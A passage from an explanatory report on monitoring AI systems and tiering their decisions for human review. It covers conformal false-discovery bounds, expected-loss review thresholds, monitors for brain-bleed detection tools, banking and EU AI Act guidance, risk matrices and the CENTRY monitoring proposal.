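A false discovery rate of 10% is an average, so it doesn't limit the share of false flags on any particular day. In the example with 9,999 reference claims and a fixed cut-off of 0.0005, the number of false flags averages five but reaches ten or more about 9% of the time. At least one flag in six would then be false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) adds the objection that users must fix the target in advance. An insurer that sees few flags at 5% and then tries 10% loses the guarantee, because its choice depends on the data.

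Their alternative is an upper bound on the actual share of false flags that holds for every cut-off at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The user can therefore pick any cut-off after seeing the results. Because the p-values of normal cases depend only on ranks, a computer can simulate their joint behaviour to calculate the bound without knowing anything about the claims or the detector.

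1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1. Treat the first n as reference scores and the rest as the scores of new cases, and calculate the p-values.
2. For each cut-off t, measure how far the share of p-values at or below t exceeds t, relative to √(t(1 − t)), and record the largest excess.
3. Repeat this many times and find the excess that 90% of the simulations do not surpass. This gives a curve G(t) that limits the share of p-values at or below each cut-off.
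4. If R(t) real claims have p-values of at most t, the share of false flags among them is at most mG(t)/R(t).

Song and colleagues tighten the bound by estimating an upper limit on the number of normal cases and by using the fact that adding ten flags to a list can add at most ten false ones.

In a simulation with 1,000 reference cases and 1,000 new ones, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at all cut-offs in 96 of 100 runs. In a test on drug data, where a false discovery was a selected drug that did not bind strongly enough to its target, it held in 92 of 100. Both results are consistent with the guaranteed 90%. In the drug test, a user also started with a target of 5% false discoveries and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false discoveries was above the final target but below the simultaneous bound.

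Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound covering all cut-offs can be loose at any single one, and that the method does not yet handle covariate shift. The insurer would also have to start the range of cut-offs much lower. In the simulation, step 2 considered only cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99, and below 0.01 the curve stays at its value for 0.01. With 10,000 claims, this allows for at least 100 false flags before any tightening, which is of little use for a list of 55.

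### Software

Hennhöfer and colleagues present nonconform, a Python package that implements many of these methods. It calculates conformal p-values from an existing detector's scores and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It can also make the adjustment for a particular reference set. An organisation can add a reference set to a detector already in use without retraining the detector. The package also includes weighted p-values and test martingales for data that change over time.

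In the authors' demonstration on the Shuttle data, with 1,000 reference cases and a 20% target for the share of false flags, 18% of flags were false and 99% of anomalies were detected. Shuttle is the easiest of the datasets Bates and colleagues used, so these results show that the software works but not what performance an insurer should expect.

The package also offers ways around the limit on how small a p-value can be. Cross-validation trains the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, so every normal case can be used for both training and reference. This gives finer p-values from the same data, but the guarantees are weaker or only approximate. Another option fits a smooth curve to the reference scores and reads the p-value off the curve, which allows arbitrarily small values. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that this option is not conformal and does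 not guarantee control of false flags in finite samples. With 999 reference claims, a p-value of 0.00001 depends entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the highest reference score.

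## Assigning individual decisions to risk tiers

An insurer might let payments in one risk tier go out unchecked and have an adjuster review those in another before they go out. The right tier for a decision depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review, as well as the calibrated probability of error.

### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of a review, which for now always corrects the mistake. Letting the decision stand costs pL on average and reviewing it costs c, so the insurer should review if

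pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose a review costs $20. If a wrong decision on a claim would cost $2,000, the insurer should review the claim when the probability of error is above 1%. If a wrong decision would cost $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so no single cut-off suits both claims. If the insurer used 1% for all claims, it would not review a $100,000 claim with a 0.9% probability of error, which would save $20 but lose $900 on average.

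This follows the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets out. C. K. Chow applied it to classifiers in 1970. Under his rule, a classifier abstains when its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of abstaining, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case. The REJEX detector could not handle varying costs.

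Chow's rule uses only the side of the threshold on which the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. This answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The earlier Venn-Abers range of 0.47% to 0.49%, for example, is precise enough to pass a $2,000 claim. The decision is unclear only for claims of about $4,200, whose threshold of 0.476% lies inside the range. Small errors near a threshold also cost little. If the monitor gives 0.9% for a $2,000 claim when the true figure is 1.2%, the insurer skips a review that would have saved $4 on average. Large errors can be expensive, so the rule still depends on good calibration.

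### Pass, review or stop

An insurer can also block a payment without reviewing it. Suppose blocking a wrong payment causes no loss, and blocking a correct one causes a loss of W through delay and complaints.

| Action | Cost if the decision is wrong | Cost if it is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | L | 0 | pL |
| Review | c | c | c |
| Stop | 0 | W | (1 − p)W |

Reviewing is cheaper than stopping when p is below 1 − c/W. With W at $200, the insurer should pass a $2,000 payment if p is below 1%, review it if p is between 1% and 90%, and stop it if p is above 90%.

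*CATWAY* (2026) derives similar regions for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask a person or refuse. It keeps the confidence estimate separate from the table of losses, which reflects the operator's priorities. If a new penalty for late payments is introduced, an insurer that does the same can raise W and recalculate the thresholds without changing the monitor.

Doctors face the same three choices when they can leave a patient untreated, order a test or treat at once. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for this problem, taking into account that the test is sometimes wrong. Reviewers are sometimes wrong too. If they catch a share r of the mistakes they see and wrongly reverse a share f of right payments, a review has an expected cost of

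c + (1 − r)pL + f(1 − p)W.

Comparing this with the costs of passing and stopping gives new thresholds. The table shows the range of probabilities in which the insurer should review.

| Reviewer | $2,000 payment | $100,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1% to 90% | 0.02% to 90% |
| Misses one mistake in five | 1.25% to 30% | 0.025% to 0.89% |
| Also reverses 2% of right payments | 1.5% to 30% | 0.03% to 0.87% |

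Missed mistakes have the most effect at the upper end. When the probability of a mistake is 0.89%, reviewing the $100,000 payment costs $20 and leaves an expected loss of $178, which together are as much as stopping the payment would cost. The insurer would then block payments even though about 99% of them are right. A second review would be better. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, only one mistake in 25 would get past both, and the expected cost would fall to about $76. But their misses may not be independent, because some files are difficult for everyone.

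The catch rate also varies between cases. According to *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), the best policy hands over a case when the system's expected loss on it exceeds the person's by enough. A high probability of error therefore doesn't justify review by itself. An adjuster who has only the photographs of the damp ceiling will be wrong about as often as the system, so the insurer would pay $20 for a review with no benefit.

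*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) estimates each reviewer's probability of error, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost within each reviewer's workload limit. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. The analysts were simulated, so the result doesn't establish that an insurer could estimate real adjusters' error rates well enough to use this method.

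### A fixed number of reviews a day

The expected-loss rule may select more claims than adjusters have time to review. For example, 550 of the day's claims might exceed their thresholds when adjusters can review only 300.

| Claims | Probability of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | $500 | $35 |
| 400 | 3.5% | $2,000 | $70 |
| 50 | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

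If adjusters start with the highest probabilities, they review the first group and half of the second, correcting about 14 mistakes and preventing $17,500 in losses. If they start with the highest expected losses, they review the third group and 250 claims from the second. They correct about nine mistakes but prevent $42,500 in losses. Precision falls from 4.7% to 3.0%, so an insurer that judged its monitor by precision would choose the worse ranking.

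The last claims on the better list each have an expected loss of $70. With only 300 reviews available, $70 replaces the $20 review cost in the rule, and the thresholds rise from 1% to 3.5% for a $2,000 claim and from 0.02% to 0.07% for a $100,000 claim. More staff would be worthwhile, because each additional review would save $70 and cost $20.

Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, argue that a monitor's training should account for limited review capacity. An ordinary classifier is trained to be accurate on all cases, including those nobody will review. They instead trained models to rank cases so as to maximize the expected profit from a limited and uncertain number of reviews, and report higher profit and precision than with classification across a range of applications.

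An insurer that has to decide on each claim as it arrives cannot rank the whole day's claims. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) studies this problem for fraud and measures the share of frauds found when inspectors can check a given share of transactions. This measure counts every fraud equally, so for the insurer it would favour ranking by probability. An insurer that decides immediately has to set its threshold in advance, so the number of flags will vary from day to day. If claims arrive independently and the threshold selects 300 a day on average, it will select more than 317 on about one day in six. The excess could be far larger after a hailstorm.

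### When uncertainty about the probability matters

Some of a monitor's probability estimates may be more certain than others. Suppose one $2,000 claim has a 2% probability of error, estimated from thousands of similar claims. Another $2,000 claim is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 3.9% probability of error, which also averages 2%. Both claims have an expected loss of $40 and belong in the review tier.

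This holds even for an insurer that dislikes risk. Each claim has a 2% chance of costing $2,000 and otherwise costs nothing, so the two gambles are identical. Adding a safety margin because the second probability is less certain would count the uncertainty twice, since the 2% already includes it. The difference between the claims matters in some other situations.

**Further information is available.** Suppose a $5 check would reveal whether the second claim is a 0.1% or a 3.9% case. The insurer would pass a 0.1% claim, with an expected loss of $2, and pay $20 to review a 3.9% claim. Including the check, the average cost is $16, which is $4 less than reviewing at once. The check would be worthless for the claim with the firm 2%, or if the alternatives were 1.5% and 2.5%, because both are above the 1% threshold. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes this point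 about medicine, where a further test is useful only if its result could move the patient across a treatment threshold.

**The insurer can learn about some claims by reviewing others.** Suppose it receives 1,000 claims of a new type, and it is equally likely that all have a 0.1% probability of error or that all have 3.9%. Reviewing every claim would cost $20,000. The insurer could instead review 100 and pass the rest if it found no mistakes. It would find none about 90% of the time at the lower rate and 2% of the time at the higher one. The average cost, including mistakes in the claims it passed, would be about $13,200. If the insurer instead knew that every claim had a 2% probability of error, the first 100 reviews would tell it nothing new about the rest, and it should review all 1,000.

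**Losses are not always proportional to the number of mistakes.** Suppose the insurer passes those 1,000 claims and a regulator intervenes if more than 30 are wrong. The expected number of mistakes is 20 whether the 2% rate is firm or uncertain. The chance of exceeding 30 is about 1% if the rate is firm, but about 46% if all the claims share the same uncertain rate. The size of each loss may also depend on the rate. If a mistake costs $3,000 in the 3.9% case and $1,000 in the 0.1% case, the average of the two costs is still $2,000, but the expected loss per claim is $59 instead of $40.

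**The estimate may be biased.** Suppose the insurer has labels for 100 claims of each type and uses the observed error rate as the probability of a mistake. Even if the true rate were 2% for every type, about 13% of types would have no mistakes in their samples. The insurer would assign those types a probability of zero and never review them. The insurer can correct the estimate by combining it with the rate for similar types, and then apply the ordinary rule.

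### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

Tiers have been tested on tools that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) to monitor a commercial, FDA-cleared tool. The tool reports whether it finds a bleed, but outsiders can't access its internal workings, so EMM runs five other networks on the same scan and counts how many agree with the tool. The five networks have different architectures, and Fang and colleagues trained them separately on 18,370 public scans.

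They set the categories using radiologists' advice and the tool's accuracy at each level of agreement, without assigning costs to mistakes or reviews.

| Networks that agree | Tool reports a bleed | Tool reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

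In the decreased category, the radiologist may disregard the tool and read the scan as usual. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible responses as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look and seeking a second opinion. The thresholds are surprisingly lenient towards negative results. If four of the five networks detect a bleed that the tool missed, the scan still falls into the middle category, although missing a bleed is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm.

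The test used 2,919 CT studies, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Agreement is informative because the tool was wrong four times as often when at least one network disagreed. All six models were wrong together in 138 of 2,919 cases, which Fang and colleagues emphasise is only 4% (it is closer to 5%). But these cases make up 23% of the tool's 592 errors, and in each one EMM would have increased the radiologist's confidence in a wrong result.

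Most of them were missed bleeds. The paper's counts add up only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the tool's results. On that reading, the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks agreed with it on 117 of these. Many of these were very faint. Training the networks separately does not make their errors independent, because the same scans can be difficult for all of them. In a smaller set of 281 labelled scans, bleed size was the main predictor of agreement on scans that showed a bleed.

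#### Gains, false alarms and prevalence

Fang and colleagues then estimated what would happen if radiologists reviewed every scan in the decreased category and were always right. They resampled the data so that 30%, 15% or 5% of scans had a bleed. When the tool reported a bleed, review raised accuracy by 4.7%, 11% and 38% respectively, relative to the tool's starting accuracy, and false alarms (reviews of results that were already right) amounted to 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. When the tool reported no bleed, accuracy rose by 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, and false alarms amounted to 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewing the flagged negative results is worthwhile only when 30% of scans have a bleed.

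These percentages are hard to compare because the gains are relative to the tool's accuracy on one kind of result, while the false alarm figures appear to be percentages of all scans. Converting both to approximate numbers per 1,000 scans changes the comparison.

| Prevalence | False bleeds corrected | False alarms on positive results | Missed bleeds found | False alarms on negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
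| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

As bleeds become rarer, a larger share of the tool's positive results are false, so reviewing them corrects more mistakes. Its negative results become more reliable, so reviewing them finds fewer missed bleeds. Even at 5% prevalence, about 18 reviews of negative results would find four missed bleeds. Under the expected-loss rule, these reviews are worthwhile if the loss from a missed bleed is more than about five times the loss from a review, which seems very likely. The conclusion that false alarms outweigh the benefit at low prevalence depends on comparing percentages without weighing how serious each kind of mistake is.

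The benefit to patients may still be smaller than the table suggests. Radiologists who read every scan would find some of these bleeds without EMM, and they would not correct every flagged mistake. The flagged negative results also contain only about 19% of the bleeds the tool missed, or roughly 100 of the 532 in the original data. That is slightly fewer than the 117 on which EMM would have increased confidence.

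The paper is inconsistent about which departments would benefit. It says the three levels of prevalence are close to those in emergency, inpatient and outpatient care at its hospital, but its methods section reports 34.8% for inpatients, 9.1% for outpatients and 6.5% for emergency patients. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats the claim that the net gain for negative results occurs at a prevalence typical of emergency departments. By the measured figures, inpatient care is the setting closest to 30%.

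A hospital that wanted to build its own version would need labelled scans for each task. Performance improved little beyond about 10,000 training scans, and four or five networks were enough. But at 5% prevalence, some versions trained on less data did better, possibly because 41% of the training scans showed a bleed and those trained on more had adapted to that share. Fang and colleagues also report in their 2026 policy brief that performance differed by gender, age and race.

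### Sending results below 60% confidence to review

A simpler approach uses the tool's own confidence. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 CT scans from a German university hospital. The prototype found 294 of 314 bleeds and raised 101 false alarms. Its confidence score runs from 50% to 100% and combines the distance from the decision threshold with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. The researchers tried cut-offs from 55% to 100% and counted every scan below the cut-off as suspicious.

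They chose a confidence cut-off of 60%, which added 73 scans to the radiologists' workload, or 2.5% of the total. Missed bleeds fell from 20 to 16, although the paper describes this as a reduction of three. If the reduction was four, about one in 18 of the additional scans contained a bleed that the tool had missed, compared with about one in 128 of all its negative results. Low confidence was therefore a useful signal, and reviewing these scans is worthwhile if catching a missed bleed is worth more than about 18 extra readings. But the tool's confidence was at least 60% for 16 of the 20 bleeds it missed, so the cut-off left most of its misses undetected.

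The paper's main evidence for the cut-off is that the AUROC was 0.797 for all scans and 0.865 for those above 60%. It is unclear what this AUROC measures, because a tool with the prototype's sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 96.2% would normally have one of about 0.95 or more for detecting bleeds. The two values also come from different sets of scans, and removing uncertain cases can raise the AUROC without making the tool any better at the rest. Tombach and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same scans they used to evaluate it, all from one type of scanner, and say that other hospitals would have to reassess it.

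### Tiers based on Youden's index

In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues set tiers from uncertainty alone. Their network predicts diabetes from health survey data, and its uncertainty grows as cases get further from the training data. They call uncertainty low up to 0.010, medium up to 0.034 and high above that. The network's users consider consequences only when deciding what to do in each tier.

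The upper boundary is the greatest uncertainty in the validation data, so a single extreme case determines it, and adding more validation data can only raise it. The lower boundary is the threshold that maximises Youden's index,

J = detection rate − false alarm rate,

which is the same as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here a prediction counts as flagged if its uncertainty is above the threshold.

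Choosing a threshold with the index implicitly assumes costs, although the index contains none. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the implied costs depend on how common the condition is. If a share π of decisions is wrong, maximising J treats one missed mistake as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms. At the insurer's error rate of 0.5%, that is 199 false alarms. With calibrated probabilities, maximising J means reviewing every claim whose probability of error is above the 0.5% average. At $20 a review, this threshold is right only for claims where a wrong decision costs $4,000. It leads to too many reviews of $2,000 claims and too few of $100,000 claims.

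The weight the index gives to a missed mistake also changes for no good reason. If the insurer's error rate doubled to 1%, the index would give each missed mistake the weight of 99 false alarms, as though mistakes had become half as serious. Smits makes the same point with lung cancer, which is more common in men than in women. An oncologist who used the index separately for each sex would treat a missed cancer as less serious in a man than in a woman.

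Smits does not reject the index altogether. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only leads to a visit to the doctor, a high implied cost for missed cases may be appropriate. Nor does a better choice require precise costs, since a rough idea of which mistake is worse already helps. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a generalised index that multiplies specificity by

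R = (net cost of a false alarm / net benefit of a detection) × (1 − π)/π.

For the insurer, R is 2.0 for $2,000 claims and 0.04 for $100,000 claims. Youden's index sets it to 1 for both.

### Reviewers under many alerts

All these calculations assume that reviewers are equally careful however many files they receive. The evidence on this is indirect. Tombach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' accuracy fell over the working day and the quality of residents' reports declined during their shifts. That research concerns long hours and does not isolate the effect of false alarms. Neither brain-bleed study measured whether radiologists paid less attention after a series of false alarms, though Fang and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can reduce trust in a monitor.

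Even a moderate decline in attention could cancel the benefit of a longer review list. In the earlier example, the 300 claims with the highest expected losses account for $42,500 in expected losses. If adjusters catch 95% of mistakes, they prevent about $40,400. Reviewing all 550 claims would cost another $5,000 and cover $56,500 in expected losses. At the same catch rate, adjusters would prevent about $53,700, so the longer list would be well worth its cost. If the extra work lowered their catch rate to 80%, they would prevent only $45,200. That is $4,800 more than with the shorter list, which would not cover the cost of the extra reviews.

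The insurer can measure this decline by adding files with known mistakes to the review list and comparing the share of these mistakes that adjusters catch on short and long lists. The planted files would also help explain a low number of corrections. Most flagged files contain no mistake, so a low number could mean that the monitor is flagging the wrong claims or that the adjusters have stopped reading carefully, and the catch rate would distinguish between the two.

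## Assigning whole AI systems to risk tiers

Organisations can also sort entire AI systems into tiers. A system's tier determines how closely the organisation watches it, including how many of its decisions reviewers check at random, how often someone retests it and who has to approve changes. Each decision still has its own tier, which determines only whether it passes, goes to a reviewer or stops. Most windscreen claims will therefore pass without review even if the claims system is in the highest tier.

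Error rates alone are a poor basis for assigning these tiers. Suppose the insurer also has a model that sorts 5,000 incoming emails a day by department. It misdirects 2% of them, and each of those 100 mistakes costs $5 in staff time, or $500 a day. The claims system has a quarter of that error rate and makes only 50 mistakes a day, but each one costs $2,000, so the daily loss is $100,000, 200 times the email model's.

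NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and recommends more oversight for more serious risks. However, NIST's later report on monitoring treats the link between risk and monitoring intensity as an open question.

### Materiality in US banking guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, describes how to judge a model's importance using four main concepts. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026, jointly with two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace guidance from 2011.

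- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio that the model affects.
- **Purpose** is a qualitative matter. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.
- **Materiality** combines exposure and purpose.
- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself. It depends on the model's assumptions and complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.

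A model's overall risk is its inherent risk judged in the context of its materiality, so a complicated model poses little risk if it affects nothing important. Even an accurate model can pose a high risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

The insurer is not a bank, but it could classify its own models in the same way.

| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims system | High | Decides what the insurer pays | Material |
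| Email sorter | Low | Saves staff time | Immaterial |
| Reserve estimates for a small product | Low | Meets a regulatory requirement | Material |

Either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to make a model material, so the third model qualifies. Its inherent risk may still be much lower than the claims system's, in which case it would need less testing.

The agencies suggest that a bank may only need to identify immaterial models, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that could make them material. The email sorter could become material if the insurer began using it to find complaints with a legal deadline. A misdirected email might then cost far more than $5, even though the model and its error rate had not changed.

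Banks should also assess the risk of all their models together, because assigning each model a tier separately would not reveal the risks they share. For example, if the insurer trained its claims system and its fraud detector on the same files, a gap in those files could cause both to fail at once.

The guidance leaves the number of tiers and their thresholds to each bank, and the agencies expect similar models to pose different risks at different banks. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a wrongly refused customer's hardship counts only if it leads to costs for the bank, such as compensation or fines.

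SR 26-2 is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaced a conventional credit model with a language model would move the same loan decisions outside the guidance, even though greater complexity raises inherent risk under the guidance's own criteria. The agencies leave the controls for such systems to each bank's general risk management. According to the OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about how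 banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Tiers by use in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns AI systems to risk tiers according to their intended use. It prohibits some uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for certain others, such as chatbots, and places few requirements on most of the rest. Banerjee and Raju (2026) point out in *CENTRY* that an organisation therefore has to check whether a use is legal before it decides how much risk to accept.

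The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling motor or home claims. An insurer's health pricing model could be high-risk even if it served only a few hundred customers, while a claims system that loses $100,000 a day might not be. Making the pricing model more accurate wouldn't lower its legal tier, because the tier depends on the use, not the error rate. Some systems with a listed use are exempt, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile individuals are never exempt.

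The Act gives monitoring duties to both the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An insurer that built its own pricing model would have both sets of duties. The Act does not prescribe a detection rate or a statistical test, so the insurer would still have to choose its own monitor.

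These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The *National Law Review* reported the new dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

### Risk matrices

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with classes of probability on one axis and classes of severity on the other. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on September 8, 2026, is one example. Users rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The table shows the bands for likelihood and for one type of impact, financial loss.

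| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

A 4% chance of losing £20 million scores 5 (likelihood 1 × severity 5) and has an expected loss of £800,000. An 85% chance of losing £12,000 scores 10 (likelihood 5 × severity 2) and has an expected loss of £10,200. The second risk scores twice as high even though the first has about 78 times the expected loss. One reason is that a catastrophic loss counts only five times as much as a negligible one, although it is at least 100 times as large.

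The score also depends on what counts as the event, because the likelihood scale doesn't specify a period or number of decisions. If the event is a mistake on one claim, it has a 0.5% probability and costs $2,000, so (reading the bands in dollars) the claims system scores 1, the lowest possible score. If the event is a year's mistakes, they are practically certain and cost $36.5 million, so the same system scores 25, the highest possible score.

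Tony Cox published an influential critique of risk matrices in 2008. Even the simplest matrix can put the smaller of two risks in a higher tier. This matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. Hazards that are low on both scales go in the lowest tier, those that are high on both go in the highest, and the rest go in the middle. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.49 is in the lowest tier, while one with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 is in the middle tier, even though the first has about 47 times the expected loss (0.2401 versus 0.0051).

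*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks one of Cox's examples of such an inversion. The example uses a matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C to compare environmental hazards such as fuel leaks.

Inversions become much more frequent when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. The blog Eight to Late (2009), summarizing Cox's argument, explains that this pattern is quite common and can make a matrix do worse than random ranking. Suppose every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard in the lowest tier then has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125. A hazard in the middle tier has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while random ranking would get half of them right on average.

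AI systems can easily follow this pattern. In the earlier example with limited review capacity, the $500 claims had a 7% probability of error and the $100,000 claims only 0.5%.

### The case for matrices

Matrices do much better when probability and severity are unrelated. If the two are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the simple matrix puts about 37.5% of randomly chosen pairs of risks in the same tier and ranks about 92% of the remaining pairs correctly. The example of 0.49 and 0.51 is an extreme case that shows how large an error can be, so it can't be used to estimate how often errors occur.

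Cox called a matrix weakly consistent if every risk in the highest tier has a greater expected loss than every risk in the lowest. The simple matrix meets this condition, since expected losses are at most 0.25 in its lowest tier and at least 0.25 in its highest. For financial losses, the UK scores would also meet it if an organisation set the lowest tier at 4 or below and the highest at 16 or above. The expected loss would then be under £50,000 in the lowest tier and at least £100,000 in the highest. This order would not be guaranteed for scores from 5 to 15, which include both the 4% chance of losing £20 million and the 85% chance of losing £12,000. The organisation could use the matrix for risks in the highest and lowest tiers and calculate expected losses for the rest.

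Another defence is that new AI systems have little history from which to estimate probabilities. The toolkit acknowledges this and recommends combining data with expert judgement. It also covers harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of public trust, and is presented as a starting point. A matrix can at least get staff from different departments to discuss the same list of risks and record their judgements.

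This is a good reason to use rough classes, but it doesn't justify multiplying their level numbers. A probability band of 5% to 20% and a loss band of £200,000 to £1 million already imply an expected loss between £10,000 and £200,000. That range preserves more information than a score of 8 and requires no additional data. If nobody can express a harm in money, a rating may be the best available summary. Even then, the organisation should compare the two or three most serious risks directly instead of relying on the scores to rank them.

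### Updating a system's tier from a sample

Both a matrix and an expected-loss estimate become outdated if nobody redoes them. A probabilistic approach treats the system's error rate as unknown and updates its estimate of that rate as new evidence comes in.

Suppose the insurer puts a system in its highest tier when mistakes cost more than $150,000 a day. If the system handles 10,000 claims a day and each mistake costs $2,000 on average, that limit is an error rate of 0.75%. The insurer starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, then reviews 1,000 randomly chosen claims. It can estimate the error rate with ExCeeD's formula for ranks, with the number of wrong claims as the count. If five claims are wrong, the estimate is 6/1,002, or 0.6%, and there is a 24% probability that the true rate is above 0.75%. A month later, the insurer reviews another 1,000 claims and finds 12 wrong.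 The combined estimate rises to 0.9%, and the probability that the system belongs in the highest tier rises to 75%.

The insurer can then decide how sure it needs to be before changing the tier. If too little monitoring would cost much more than too much, it might change the tier at 24%. This calculation assumes that the error rate was the same in both months and that the average loss is known. It also does not show why the system made more mistakes.

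### Hidden risk states in CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY is a more ambitious proposal. It is meant to estimate a system's risk after every interaction, identify the likely source and change the system's configuration if the risk becomes too high.

One approach defines risk as expected loss, divides it among the system's dataset, hardware and model, and gives each component a maximum acceptable risk, or budget. The division is a practical simplification, because a mistake might arise when a particular model handles a particular dataset badly, so that neither is the sole cause.

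CENTRY cannot observe these component risks, so it represents them as hidden states. There are four:

z = (z_F, z_D, z_H, z_M).

The first state describes the current interaction and can change quickly. The others describe the risk associated with the dataset, hardware and model, and change more slowly. CENTRY represents each state with a bell curve, whose mean is the best estimate and whose spread shows the uncertainty. The initial curves are based on what people know about the components, such as where the data came from or how robust the model is.

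CENTRY treats the monitored system as a black box and sees only its inputs and actions. At each step it does the following.

1. It predicts the next interaction from its current beliefs.
2. It compares the prediction with what happens. The surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability it had assigned to the observed interaction.
3. It revises its beliefs about the hidden states. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a state is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if that state were true. CENTRY uses a trained network to approximate this calculation.
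4. It converts the belief about each component into a risk rating between 0 and 1, and chooses an intervention based on the ratings.
5. It updates its own models and projects the beliefs forward to the next step, taking the intervention into account.

Unexpected behaviour can prompt an investigation, but it does not determine a system's risk rating. Banerjee and Raju note that such behaviour may be harmless, and that a system may cause harm without doing anything unexpected. If a claims system has always refused a certain type of valid claim, another refusal would not be surprising.

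### From rating to action: a medication example

Banerjee and Raju illustrate the process, using invented numbers, with an assistant that retrieves documents to answer clinicians' questions about medication. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had assigned a probability of 96% to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident answer without sources. The reply's surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.22, which exceeds the example's threshold of 2.5.

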